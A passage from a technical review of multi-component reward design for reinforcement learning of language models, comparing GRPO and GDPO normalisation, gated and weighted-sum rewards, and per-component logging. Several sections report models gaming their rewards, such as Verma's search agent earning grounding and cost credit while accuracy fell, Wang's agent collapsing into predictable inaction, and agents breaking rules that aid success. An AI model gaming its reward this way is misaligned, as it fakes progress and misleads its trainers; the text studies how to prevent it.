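GRPO makes the miscredited answer slightly less likely, and GDPO makes it more likely. The numbers would be the same if the citation were genuine, and a designer trying to teach a model to cite might then prefer the increase from GDPO. An engineer therefore has more reason to check the detectors of rare components before switching to GDPO.

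### Results from other teams

Ye and colleagues also report better captions with GDPO than with GRPO, and Chen and colleagues report that GDPO improved accuracy in answering questions about images by about 2% on average.

*Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) tested separate normalisation of reward components with very different scales. The team trained models on mathematics without reference answers, using two signals from the model itself. One is the share of rollouts in the group that reach the same final answer. The other, self-certainty, measures how confidently the model picks each token. When the two were added before normalising, self-certainty dominated the update by roughly a factor of ten and the agreement signal had almost no effect.

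With separate normalisation and equal weights, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model kept about 88.9% of its peak score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after 340 steps, while models trained on either signal alone had fallen to 0%. Keeping that score also required a penalty on abrupt changes to the 2% of tokens most responsible for making the model's outputs uniform. Without the penalty, the model degenerated at around step 240. The study still supports normalising components separately over adding them raw.

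Verma trained a search agent, built on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with a reward that had five components: word overlap with the reference answer, grounding in the retrieved text, cost, redundancy and a penalty on actions. Four variants, labelled G1 to G4, normalised each component within the group, but none beat an earlier version that combined the components in one gated sum. Verma describes the method as the book's own decomposition, separate from NVIDIA's GDPO. Its normalising and weighting steps match GDPO's, but the chapter mentions no batch step.

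Verma blames correlation between the components, but this can't be the whole explanation. Verma's reasoning is that an agent that searches well tends to ground its answer well and also to cost more, so normalising each component separately gives the model contradictory signals. But components that rise together reinforce each other when added, and only the opposition between grounding and cost would cancel, as it also can in an ordinary sum. Normalisation does, however, change the relative size of the components. A minor penalty that barely varied in the gated sum now varies as much as the answer score, unless its weight is small enough to compensate. That fits Verma's note on G4 that the signal from the answer score was diluted.

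The runs can't settle the question. G1 and G2 have no recorded best score, and G2 crashed or became unstable. G3 ran out of memory at around step 213, and G4 had learned nothing when it stopped at around step 250, whereas the gated sum has results from steps 250, 500 and 750. Verma lists one outcome for each variant, with no repeats under different random seeds, and the variants also changed the components. Verma calls the four failures a clean negative that points to a problem with the premise that the components are independent, but the book's diagnosis of G3 includes an implementation fault. The failures show only that the method was hard to get working on this agent.

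### A small component that took over training

Normalisation can also enlarge a component that the designer meant to be minor. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) is the most thorough demonstration, a study of Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks.

The agent received a reward of 10 for completing a task and nothing for failing. It lost 0.1 for each invalid action. At every step it also predicted a few features of what it would see next, such as its location, and a rule compared the prediction with the game's response. The prediction component was 0.1 times the change in accuracy since the previous step. Over an episode, this component could add or subtract at most 0.1, one hundredth of the reward for success.

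In all three models, prediction accuracy reached 100% while task success fell to zero. Task success first reached 0% at step 30 in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, step 65 in the 8-billion model and step 85 in the 4-billion model. The two larger models improved before they declined, and the 8-billion model peaked at 40.6% at step 20.

The cause is the cancellation of constants that makes dead components harmless. When every attempt in a group fails, the success component is 0 for all of them and drops out. If the prediction component accounts for most of the differences that remain, a group's rewards are roughly a constant plus λs_i, where λ is the weight and s_i the prediction score, and the advantage becomes

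A_i = (λs_i − λ·mean(s)) / (λ·std(s)) = (s_i − mean(s)) / std(s)

When every attempt in a group fails, the weight on the prediction reward cancels out of the advantages. Four failed attempts with prediction rewards of 0.02, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.06 get advantages of −1.22, 0, 0 and 1.22, and rewards a tenth of that size would give the same advantages. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the 4-billion-parameter model collapsed with each. The largest advantages were about 7 to 9, well above the 1.22 in the example, because the software pooled every step of every attempt in a group, up to 200 values.

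This created a feedback loop in which the model learned to go where its predictions were safe, failed more often, and so produced more groups consisting entirely of failures. In a replay, the collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter model visited 1.25 locations per episode, against 4.6 for a healthy model, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time. Only 0.5% of its actions were invalid, against 17.3% for the healthy model. Two of the three components therefore looked excellent. The total would have revealed the failure here, because success was worth far more than anything else, but an engineer would need the separate values to find the cause.

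Once a model had collapsed, nothing that Wang tried brought it back. With no successes and perfect predictions, neither component differed between rollouts, so there was almost nothing left to learn from. Prevention worked better, as the results for the 4-billion model on 140 test games show:

| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Task success |
|---|---|
| No prediction component (three seeds) | 42.9%, 40.7%, 48.6% |
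| Prediction component, ordinary GRPO (two seeds) | 0.7%, 0.0% |
| Prediction component, normalised separately as in GDPO (two seeds) | 27.9%, 32.1% |
| Prediction component, all-failure groups removed | 40.7% |
| Prediction component, no division by the standard deviation | 52.9% |
| No prediction component, no division by the standard deviation | 57.9% |

Separate normalisation prevented the collapse, but both runs finished below the ordinary baselines with the same seeds. Wang capped the prediction component's contribution at its weight of 0.1, and suggests it still did harm because normalisation scales even tiny differences up to that cap. The confidence intervals of these runs overlap those of the baselines, so the deficit is less certain than the collapse.

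Removing the division by the standard deviation saved training here, but Liu and colleagues found that the same change stopped their model from learning the format. The division enlarges the updates from groups whose rollouts differ only slightly. In tool calling, those probably include groups where every call is equally right or wrong and only the format differs, which is worth learning. In ALFWorld, they were groups of failed rollouts that differed in how predictable they were. If so, neither setting is safe by default, and the choice depends on whether the designer wants to reinforce those small differences.

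The collapse is well supported within its setting. It appeared in eleven runs, including runs on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where one model succeeded 1% of the time with the prediction component and about 60% without it. Most of the other configurations used one seed each, and every ALFWorld and WebShop comparison used Qwen3 models and the same prediction reward design.

Other prediction rewards have done better in the same game. *Role-Agent* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.41 between its prediction reward and task success over 200 ALFWorld rollouts from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

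A correlation like that does not establish that better predictions caused the success. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO to predict ALFWorld's next response, and compared three rewards. One scored the prediction against the true response, another against a response from an unrelated moment in the game, and the third was a coin flip. When the prompt listed the available actions, the model completed 11.5% of tasks before training. After training, it completed 37.3% with the true responses, 34.6% with the mismatched ones and 30.4% with the coin flips. When the prompt left out the list, the model trained on true responses did worst, at 9.0% against 14.5% and 14.3% for the other two.

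## Weighted sums and gates: what each one hides

In Wang's game experiments, a minor component dominated training in groups where every attempt failed. A weighted sum can also fail less noticeably, even when every component works as designed, because it rewards each component separately and gains on some can offset a loss on another. Putting the minor components behind a gate prevents that trade but makes the score less informative about them.

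### The search agent

Verma's search agent answers factual questions by sending queries to a search tool that covers Wikipedia. Verma first trained it on a single reward, F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the words of the answer overlap with those of the reference answer. But F1 gives the same score to an agent that searches and reads as to one that answers from memory and happens to be right as often. Verma therefore added four components that score how the agent works:

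R = F1 + w_g · grounding − w_c · cost − w_r · redundancy − w_a · action

Grounding compares the words of the answer with the passages the agent retrieved. Cost counts searches and turns, redundancy measures how similar the queries are to one another, and the action penalty applies to malformed tool calls.

At step 500 the run looked healthy. Exact match, the share of held-out questions where the answer matches the reference exactly, averaged 26.8%. By step 1,000 the training score had reached about 0.50, grounding was about 88%, and the agent made about one search per question, but exact match had fallen to 19.9%. At step 1,302 the run collapsed, with outputs hitting the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

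Verma's explanation is that the minor components give reward whether or not the answer is right, and are easier to earn than correctness. For example, an answer built from the words of an irrelevant passage is wrong but scores well on grounding. Verma argues that changing the weights would only move the problem, because a model could always earn some mixture of easy points without answering correctly.

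Verma writes that reward and accuracy diverged at step 1,302, but the book's timeline shows the gap by step 1,000 and lists the training score as collapsed at step 1,302. Verma also writes that the agent learned to search a lot, but in the timeline it searches about once. The cost and redundancy penalties encourage a single search, which is probably too few for many of the test questions because they require the agent to connect facts from several pages. When Verma had earlier raised the turn limit to four, accuracy on such questions rose by about 15 points.

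The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the timeline doesn't include the number of questions used for the two accuracy figures. Early evaluations in the project used about 36 questions per dataset. If these evaluations used the same number on each of the six datasets in Verma's scorecard, a drop of 6.9 points would be about 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but could be chance.

### Gating on correctness

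Verma's fix keeps F1 outside and puts everything else behind a gate that depends on F1:

R = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · (w_g · grounding − w_c · cost − w_r · redundancy − w_a · action)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The gate F1 · σ(F1) is 0 when F1 is 0, about 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and about 0.73 when F1 is 1. Even a perfect answer therefore gets only about 73% of the reward from the other components.

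To see what the gate changes, suppose the bracket is 0.3 for an agent that makes one search and grounds its answer, and −0.4 for one that makes ten near-identical searches.

| Rollout | Weighted sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, one search | 1.3 | 1.22 |
| Right answer, ten searches | 0.6 | 0.71 |
| Wrong answer, one search | 0.3 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, ten searches | −0.4 | 0 |

The difference matters most in a group where every answer is wrong. Under the weighted sum, such a group still trains the agent to make one tidy search but provides no signal about correctness. Under the gated reward, every rollout scores zero and the group has no effect. If the agent gets most questions wrong, such groups are common, and the weighted sum can often reinforce tidy searches that end in wrong answers.

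### Which tests finished

Verma then removed parts of the design one at a time. The tests of the reward's structure produced results, but the tests of individual components mostly did not.

| What Verma changed | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| F1 alone | Stopped at about step 600 | Collapsed, with many needless searches |
| Weighted sum with no gate | Finished | Survived, but did worse and declined |
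| Gate kept, Clip-Cov removed | Finished | Survived, but swung up and down |
| Constant in place of the gate | Finished | Worst of the four structural changes |
| Grounding removed | Ran out of memory at about step 618 | Partial; grounding appears essential |
| Cost removed | Paused at about step 250 | None |
| Redundancy removed | Still queued | None |

Clip-Cov is a limit on certain token updates that keeps the model's outputs varied. No test in the list removes the action penalty.

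The second row weakens the original diagnosis. The weighted sum did worse without its gate, which supports Verma's claim about accuracy, but this time it did not collapse. The earlier runs that collapsed at steps 1,302 and 1,416 may therefore have lacked something besides the gate, and Clip-Cov is an obvious candidate. Doubling the length limit ruled out a different explanation, but not this one. Verma's summary of the tests is therefore milder than the chapter on the gate. Verma concludes that gating improves how well the agent learns, and that other parts of the design keep it from collapsing.

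In the fourth row, if the gate is a constant, the formula becomes a weighted sum with smaller weights, so this run tested nearly the same thing as the ungated one. Yet one of the two came out worst, which suggests that either the weights matter more than Verma allows or single runs differ by chance. Verma describes these outcomes in words, without scores or repeated seeds.

There is no reliable figure for how much accuracy the gate added. Two evaluations of the best gated agent, both with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma does not resolve the discrepancy.

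### Why a graded gate helps

Verma prefers a smooth gate to a hard one partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, meaning that small changes in F1 produce small, well-defined changes in the reward. A hard gate, on this view, makes the updates unstable near the threshold. But the training algorithm never differentiates the reward. In its simplest form the update follows

∇J = E[ R(y) · ∇ log π(y) ]

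where y is an output, π(y) is the probability that the model produces it, and E is the average over outputs. GRPO puts the advantage in place of R(y). Either way, the reward enters as a number that multiplies the gradient of the model's own log-probability. The algorithm needs only the number, and a hard gate supplies one as well as a smooth gate does. F1 is itself a ratio of word counts, so nothing could pass a gradient through it to the model in any case.

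Verma's other reason, that a graded gate separates answers a hard gate would score the same, does hold up. Suppose grounding is worth 0.3 and two answers each have an F1 of 0.5, but only one is grounded. A gate that opens only at a perfect F1 gives both answers 0.5. Verma's gate gives the grounded answer 0.59 and the other 0.5, so the model can learn from the difference within the group.

The sigmoid contributes little to the gate. It rises only from 0.50 to 0.73 as F1 goes from 0 to 1, so the gate is close to F1 multiplied by a constant. Multiplying by F1 alone, with slightly smaller weights, would have nearly the same effect.

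A graded gate also lets some wrong answers through. Verma's claim that a wrong answer earns nothing for good behavior is true only when the answer shares no words with the reference. If the reference for the opening of the Suez Canal is "17 November 1869" and the agent writes "November 1859", one word matches. F1 is then 0.4 and the gate opens to 0.24, a third of the way to its maximum, whereas exact match would count the answer as wrong.

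### Penalties behind a gate

The gate switches off the grounding reward and all three penalties in Verma's bracket when F1 is 0. In the table above, the wrong answer after ten searches scores the same as the wrong answer after one. Verma added the cost penalty to stop the agent from making pointless searches, but the agent can make them without being penalized whenever its answer will be wrong.

In the example, ten searches lower a correct answer's score by 0.29 but don't lower a failed answer's score. If the penalties are large enough, a wrong answer can score higher than a perfect one. A perfect answer scores 1 plus 0.73 times the bracket, which is negative when the bracket is below about −1.37, while a wrong answer that shares no words with the reference scores exactly zero. Designers who gate penalties therefore need to cap the total penalty.

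A penalty belongs outside the gate if the behavior is bad regardless of the result. A malformed tool call is an example, since the agent has to learn to write valid calls before it can answer anything.

### What a gate hides

Every rollout with a closed gate gets the same score. In the question-answering example, R = g(0.6c + 0.3k + 0.1b), each reward above zero corresponds to exactly one combination of component values, but nine of the sixteen combinations score zero. These include a correct, short, well-cited answer in a broken answer block and a long, wrong, uncited answer in a well-formed one.

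A weighted sum loses this information only when someone averages it over many rollouts, but a gate loses it in each individual score. An engineer who reads a single zero can't tell which factor caused it unless the code recorded each factor's value before multiplying.

A gate can hide progress as well as failure. If the model starts citing good sources in outputs that fail a format gate, the reward doesn't change, so training doesn't reinforce the better citations.

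### Gates that rarely open

If a gate is closed on nearly every rollout, the components behind it provide almost no training signal. In GRPO, the signal is weaker than the average opening rate suggests, because the algorithm learns from differences within a group. A gated component can change the ranking of two rollouts only if the gate is open for both.

If the gate opens independently on 30% of rollouts, about 97% of groups of 16 have at least two open rollouts. If it opens on 2%, only about 4% of groups do. When a group has one open rollout and the others score zero, the open one gets an advantage of 3.75 whatever its reward is, so the components behind the gate make no difference.

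Gates have a cold-start problem. At the start of training on a hard task, a gate that depends on success is nearly always shut, and while it is shut the model receives no signal about format, grounding or anything else behind it. Verma acknowledges this as the method's main limitation. The gate worked for the search agent because F1 gives partial credit, which kept the gate at least slightly open on a meaningful share of rollouts.

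For tasks without such a signal, Verma suggests training the model on good examples first, adding partial credit or starting with easier problems. Prakash and Buvanesh's result on graph search supports the last option, since their model made progress only after they mixed easier problems into the data. Partial credit keeps the gate from cutting off the other components' signal, but it does so by letting through answers like "November 1859".

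### Three classes of reward

Verma later sorts components by when they should pay. The example is an agent that fills in forms on websites. If the reward pays for each filled field, the agent may fill fields again and again without submitting the form. If it pays for fields only when the agent submits the form successfully, a new agent that never succeeds learns nothing. Verma's answer is to divide the components into classes:

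| Class | When it pays | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | On every rollout, successful or not | Valid tool calls, safety rules, penalties for invalid or repeated actions |
| Verified progress | When a program confirms a real change on the site | Correct values present in the form, as opposed to clicks on its fields |
| Goal-gated | Only after success or verified progress | Fewer steps, a more direct path |

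The search agent's gate doesn't follow the scheme in the table. Its action penalty, for malformed calls, applies only when the gate is open, whereas under the scheme it would always apply.

Verma writes the scheme as a formula:

R = R_terminal + R_format + R_safety − R_loop + g · (R_efficiency + R_path + R_optional)

R_terminal is the reward for completing the task, and g opens on success or on verified progress. Verma recommends a hard g once the model sometimes succeeds, and a graded one before that. Unlike the table, the formula has no term that rewards verified progress, which appears only as a condition for opening the gate. If a designer copied the formula, an agent that entered the right values would gain only access to the efficiency reward. That reward could then favor an agent that enters one correct value and stops, since stopping early uses fewer steps. Rewarding progress directly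 and tying the efficiency reward to completion alone would avoid both problems.

Always-on components keep the weakness of a weighted sum, because the model can earn them while failing the task. Elsewhere, Verma describes runs in which the format reward reached its maximum while accuracy stayed at zero, and recommends gating format behind correctness and reducing its weight to zero once the model has learned it. This conflicts with keeping format always on. The two recommendations are compatible only if applied in stages, with format rewarded regardless of correctness while the model is learning it and no longer rewarded afterwards.

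Verma presents the classes as a design and reports no training run comparing them with a simpler reward. Other teams have run experiments relevant to parts of the scheme.

### Lower weights or a gate

Liu and colleagues tested whether lowering a component's weight can replace a gate. They returned to their mathematics experiment with DeepSeek-R1-7B, in which staying under 4,000 tokens is much easier than answering correctly. In their curves for a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness fell.

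Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on AIME problems by at most 1.3 points. This supports Verma's view that changing the weights is an unreliable way to set priorities, although the share did clearly rise when the weight was cut to 0.25.

They then gave the length reward only to correct answers. Correctness now dipped slightly early in training and recovered. In the table, each cell shows the result with the ordinary length reward and then with the gated one:

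| Benchmark | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Over the limit, GRPO | Over the limit, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 50.2% → 53.3% | 53.1% → 57.7% | 2.1% → 29.2% | 0.2% → 12.3% |
| Olympiad Bench | 60.2% → 59.1% | 59.7% → 60.8% | 1.1% → 10.3% | 0.4% → 6.2% |
| AMC | 83.8% → 82.9% | 84.0% → 85.9% | 0.6% → 8.6% | 0.3% → 3.8% |
| Minerva | 53.2% → 53.2% | 53.8% → 53.4% | 0.2% → 2.5% | 0.1% → 1.0% |
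| MATH | 94.1% → 93.2% | 93.9% → 93.9% | 0.5% → 2.7% | 0.1% → 1.4% |

With GDPO, the gate raised accuracy on three benchmarks and barely changed it on the other two. On AIME, GDPO with the gate produced the only trained model that beat the untrained model's 55.4%. With GRPO, the gate raised accuracy on AIME and left it unchanged or slightly lower elsewhere. Liu and colleagues don't state how many training runs these figures come from, so gaps of a point or less mean little.

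The share of over-long answers rose on every benchmark with both methods. One would expect this if wrong answers escape the length pressure, as they escape the search agent's penalties. But the table doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, and difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern. Minerva is about as hard for these models as AIME, yet the share there stayed at 2.5% or below. The rise was largest where the untrained model had written the longest answers. On AIME, 85.6% of that model's answers were over the limit, compared with 41.8% on Minerva.

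Once the length reward was behind the gate, changing its weight had a more predictable effect. Reducing the weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of over-long answers. So a gate can make weights usable again, and a designer may need both a gate and weights.

### Rewarding tool use only when the answer is right

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, trained a model to judge which of two long answers is better, using search tools to check facts. Their reward adds half a point for choosing suitable tools, but only if the final judgment is correct:

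R = R_judgment + [judgment correct] · 0.5 · R_tool

The bracket is 1 if the judgment is correct and 0 otherwise. The team then tested three variants of the reward. Without the tool reward, the model became a lazy searcher that guessed from memory, wrote shorter responses and performed noticeably worse. With the tool reward doubled but still gated, performance hardly changed (the averages were 89.60 and 86.90, and the difference was not statistically significant). When the model received the tool reward regardless of the judgment, it searched excessively in both training and evaluation.

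This evidence supports the gate, but it is not very precise. Hu and colleagues show a training curve for the ungated version and describe its over-searching, but they don't give an accuracy figure to compare with the others. Neither average in the doubled-weight comparison matches the 91.33% in their main results, so the ablation may have used a different setup.

The ungated sum in this study rewarded searches and the model made too many, whereas Verma's ungated sum penalized each search and the search agent ended up making about one per question. In both cases the model moved in the direction the ungated component rewarded, even where this didn't help it get the answer right.

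Removing the component also had opposite effects. Verma's agent searched needlessly when trained on F1 alone, and Hu and colleagues' model hardly searched when trained on the judgment alone. With only a correctness reward, how much a model searches depends on its existing habits and on chance, so an engineer can't predict from one project whether the model in another will search too much or too little.

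### A gate made from the most important criteria

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to answer questions about images, using a separate checklist, or rubric, to score correctness on each question. They mark each criterion as essential or additional, compute a weighted sum over all of them, and multiply the sum by two hard gates.

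The content gate closes if the response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. The format gate closes if the response repeats itself in a loop or mixes languages. A closed gate gives a score of zero, so extra detail cannot make up for a missing essential fact, as it could in a plain weighted sum. A separate rule also gives zero to responses over the length limit, so a zero can come from any of these five failures.

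The team also rescales each criterion's scores within the group before applying the gates, because many automatic checks give scores that are close together. Text comparison, for instance, can score both a response with one error and a response with ten errors above 0.9. Rescaling widens the gap between them. Without a limit, though, the best response in a group of failures would receive full credit, so if every response in the group scores below a threshold, the rescaled scores can't exceed 0.5.

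The safeguard protects groups that fail entirely, but it doesn't protect every response in a mixed group. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and three responses score 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 on an essential criterion. After rescaling, they score 0, 0.33 and 1. The middle response passed before rescaling, but 0.33 counts as a failure, so the content gate closes and its reward becomes zero. If the first response had scored 0.6 instead of 0.4, the middle one would have been rescaled to 0.5, which counts as partly meeting the criterion, and its gate could have stayed open. To explain such a zero, an engineer would also need the other responses' scores.

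The complete method beat training on a single verified answer in all three data mixtures. Averaged over 15 benchmarks, the scores were 77.7 against 76.4, 78.1 against 76.4, and 78.2 against 77.4. The starting model scored 73.5. The main experiments don't test the gates separately from the rubrics, the rescaling and the other changes, so it isn't clear how much of the gain the gates produced. For both methods, Yu and colleagues report the checkpoint that did best on the same 15 benchmarks, which tends to inflate both scores and makes gaps of one or two points harder to interpret.

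### Rewards and penalties that ignore the outcome

Li and Shi (2026), by contrast, deliberately leave part of the reward ungated in *RLVP*. They consider agents that act for people in the real world, for example by phoning a bank. Such an agent must not call outside business hours or skip an identity check, but breaking these rules often makes success more likely, so a reward for the outcome alone can't teach the agent to follow them.

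The method keeps the outcome reward and adds a second channel. A program checks each action against fixed rules as it happens. It subtracts a penalty for a forbidden action and adds a credit for a required one, whether or not the task succeeds. Each signal applies to the tokens of the action that triggered it, so the model learns which step was wrong. The method normalises this channel separately from the outcome reward.

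Li and Shi justify leaving the path score ungated with the same property of group-relative training that makes an ungated component risky. When every attempt in a group fails, or every attempt succeeds, the outcome reward cancels and the model can learn only from differences in the path score. An agent that never succeeds can therefore still learn not to delete files, which it could not do if the path score counted only for correct attempts.

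They tested this on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a real computer system. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave these results over five seeds:

| | Outcome reward only | With path penalties and credits |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 12.2% ± 7.6 | 9.7% ± 6.0 |
| Violations per episode | 3.71 ± 0.52 | 0.66 ± 0.63 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

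Harmful actions fell by a factor of five to six, and the difference in success is well within the noise. A gate on success would have switched off the penalties in roughly nine in ten episodes.

Li and Shi cite the rise in productive actions as evidence that the agent had not become passive. But an agent collecting credits for their own sake would also take more productive actions, and three times as many brought no measurable gain in success. The result doesn't show which explanation is right, because the model was too weak for the tasks. Li and Shi list the low success rate as a limitation and leave testing a more capable model to later work. On simpler administration and customer-service tasks, which models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters could solve, the method brought violations close to zero and kept success high.

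Their rules for designing such a penalty address the ways it can fail:

- The penalty should target a specific forbidden action and never a lack of progress, because the cheapest way to avoid unproductive steps is to take none.
- The outcome reward has to remain. In their tests, a penalty by itself reduced task success to zero on every seed, as the agent learned to do nothing.
- A credit for the compliant action should accompany the penalty. Without it, learning was slower and less stable.
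- The model must be able to discover the compliant action, so they add a few scripted demonstrations at the start. The check must also be hard to fool, which for them rules out a learned judge.

The second rule may not be enough, since Wang's agent also kept its outcome reward and still collapsed. An agent can similarly obey a rule against deleting files by doing nothing, and the credits and demonstrations are meant to make acting worthwhile. Normalising the channels separately may also help, as it did in Wang's runs.

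Credit for partial progress, like that in Verma's second class, helped only where the model could already make some progress. In theorem proving, Li and Shi gave credit each time a proof checker confirmed that fewer goals remained. A 4-billion-parameter model then reached 90% success in 4.4 training iterations on average, compared with 7.0 with the outcome reward alone. In software repair, they gave credit for the fraction of hidden tests that passed. For many of the models, no early attempt passed any, so the credit was zero throughout each group of rollouts and had no effect. They recommend first collecting a few rollouts from the untrained model and measuring how much the progress score varies within each group.

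## Per-component metrics: what to log and how to read it

Li and Shi's check of how much a score varies within each group is useful for every component. A reward function already computes the values needed for this and several other measurements, so an engineer usually only has to save them.

### Seven measurements

In a batch of N rollouts, component k returns r_k,i on rollout i, and the gate is g_i. With weight w_k, the component contributes x_k,i = w_k g_i r_k,i to the reward R_i, which is the sum of these contributions over all components.

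| Metric | Formula | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw value | mean(r_k), taken before the gate | Progress or decline that a closed gate hides |
| Gate-open rate | share of rollouts with g > 0 | A gate that starves the components behind it |
| Firing rate | share of rollouts where r_k is not its default | A dead component, or one that fires on everything |
| Conditional firing rate | the same share, among rollouts with g > 0 only | A component that stays silent even when the gate is open |
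| Within-group variance | Var(x_k) over the rollouts for one prompt | A component that gives training no signal |
| Share of the mean reward | mean(x_k) / mean(R) | A saturated component that props up the total |
| Share of the reward's variance | Cov(x_k, R) / Var(R) | A component that decides nothing, or decides nearly everything |

The raw value is the easiest to get wrong. When a rollout fails the gate and the detector doesn't run, the log should record "not evaluated" instead of zero. Detectors that need little compute can run on every rollout, whether or not it passes the gate. If a detector needs a lot of compute, for example because it calls another language model, the engineer can run it on a sample of the rollouts that failed the gate.

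With a graded gate, the open rate can be high even when the gate removes most of the credit. The gate on Verma's search agent opens to 0.24 when an answer shares one word with the reference, and the open rate (the share of answers with g > 0) counts that answer the same as a perfect one. Logging the mean of g as well avoids the problem.

The two firing rates are better logged as counts than as ratios. Suppose the gate opens on one rollout at one training step, and that rollout cites a source. At the next step the gate opens on 99 rollouts, and none of them cites a source. The conditional rate averaged over the two steps is 50%, but the model cited a source in only 1% of the rollouts where it could have earned credit.

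### Shares of the mean and of the variance

The last two measurements can differ sharply. In the group of eight answers used earlier to compare GRPO with GDPO, every answer was valid and short, and four were correct. A faulty checker gave citation credit to only one answer, which was wrong.

| Component | Firing rate | Share of the mean reward | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness c | 50% | 69% | 102% |
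| Citation k | 12.5% | 9% | −2% |
| Brevity b | 100% | 23% | 0% |

Brevity is saturated here, so it supplies almost a quarter of the reward but none of its variance.

The variance share describes the update because of how GRPO computes the advantage. The distance of a reward from the group mean is the sum of the components' distances from their own means:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R) = Σ_k (x_k,i − mean(x_k)) / std(R)

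Multiplying both sides by A_i and averaging over the group makes the left side 1, since the advantages have a variance of 1, and turns each term on the right into Cov(x_k, R) / Var(R). The shares therefore add up to 100% and divide the group's advantages among the components.

The share for citations is negative here because the one answer with citation credit still scored below the group mean. A negative share over many groups means that answers scoring higher on the component tend to score lower overall, because the other components outweigh it. This would happen to citations if they made answers longer and brevity had a large weight.

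How an engineer averages the variance shares over groups can change the conclusion. Wang's game agent earned 10 for completing a task and at most 0.1 for its predictions. Suppose that every attempt fails in nine groups of four, with prediction rewards of 0.02, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.06 in each group, and that two of the four attempts succeed in a tenth group. The prediction component accounts for all of the variance in the nine failed groups and almost none in the tenth, so its average share is about 90%. If the engineer instead adds up the variances of all ten groups before dividing, the prediction component's share is below 0.01%, because the task rewards in the tenth group make up nearly all of the total variance.

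The average of 90% is the right figure for ordinary GRPO, which rescales the rewards in every group to the same spread. Hugging Face's trainer can instead skip the division by the standard deviation, or divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. The pooled figure is the better guide with either setting, because groups with large differences in reward then count for more.

### Variance within a prompt and between prompts

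The spread of a component over a whole batch has two sources:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance of the group averages

Only within-group variance can affect a group-relative update. For the model that cites only in its history answers, the citation component has a batch standard deviation of 0.5 but a within-group variance of zero, so it has no effect on the update.

Common logs do not separate within-group from between-group spread for individual components. Swift, a training library, computes the standard deviation of each reward function over all completions, but computes the within-group standard deviation only for the total reward. Hugging Face logs the fraction of samples whose group has no spread, also only for the total reward. Engineers have to calculate these within-group figures for individual components themselves.

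*SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines a convenient summary, the share of prompts whose rewards differ within the group:

η_R = P(Var_g R(q, y_g) > 0)

where q is a prompt and y_g are its sampled responses. The paper uses it for whole rewards, but it works equally well for a component. If a yes-or-no component fired independently with probability p on each of G rollouts, one would expect

η = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

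A component that fires on half of rollouts should differ within practically every group of 16. If its measured η is near zero, the prompt determines whether it fires, rather than variation in the model's behavior between rollouts. A component that fires on 1% of rollouts should differ within only about 15% of groups of 16, so a low η is expected.

The training curves in *GHPO* (2025), which adapts the amount of guidance a model gets during training, show why each component needs its own plot. Both GHPO and plain GRPO reached a near-maximal format reward early and stayed there. The accuracy reward was clearly higher with GHPO throughout. About 60% of the problems remained beyond the model's ability even in later stages. Plotting only the sum would have added nearly the same format reward to both methods, making the gap between them look proportionally smaller.

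An η that falls to zero for format marks roughly the moment when the format reward drops out of the advantages.

### How much a zero proves

Suppose a component has not fired in 256 rollouts. If its true firing rate is p and the rollouts are independent, the probability of seeing no firing at all is (1 − p)^256. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the data at 95% confidence:

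p = 1 − 0.05^(1/256) = 1.2%

For small rates, 3 divided by the number of rollouts is a good approximation.

If the component sits behind a gate, the relevant sample size is the number of times the gate opened. If it opened on only 26 of the 256 rollouts and the component never fired, the 95% upper bound on the conditional firing rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/26), or about 11%. A model that cites in one valid answer out of ten could produce this log, so the component may be working correctly.

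Lowering the bound on the conditional rate to 1% takes 299 rollouts with an open gate. If the gate opens a tenth of the time, that takes about 3,000 rollouts in total, or six steps at DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 512 rollouts per step. The model changes during those steps, so the bound describes an average of slightly different policies.

Rollouts for the same prompt are not independent either. If the 256 rollouts come from 16 questions, and the question alone determines whether the model cites, the batch contains only 16 independent observations and the bound rises to 17%. The true bound lies between 1.2% and 17%, and spreading the rollouts over more prompts lowers it.

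Reporting software can make a zero look more certain than it is. According to NVIDIA's *Aggregate Metrics*, its NeMo Gym library computes a 95% confidence interval from the mean and standard error. The standard error is zero when every value is identical, so a component that never fired gets an interval from 0 to 0. The library issues a warning but still saves that interval to the file. For 256 independent rollouts, the interval should run from 0 to about 1.2%.

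### What the logging tools record

In NeMo Gym, a reward function should return each score in three forms because the reports cover only numeric fields at the top level of the response. A score left only in the nested dictionary is missing from them.

Conversely, a working component can appear to score zero because its reporting is broken. In NVIDIA's example the separate fields default to 0.0, so if an engineer declares a field for citation support and forgets to fill it in, the report shows a mean of zero even though the trainer reads the right value from the dictionary.

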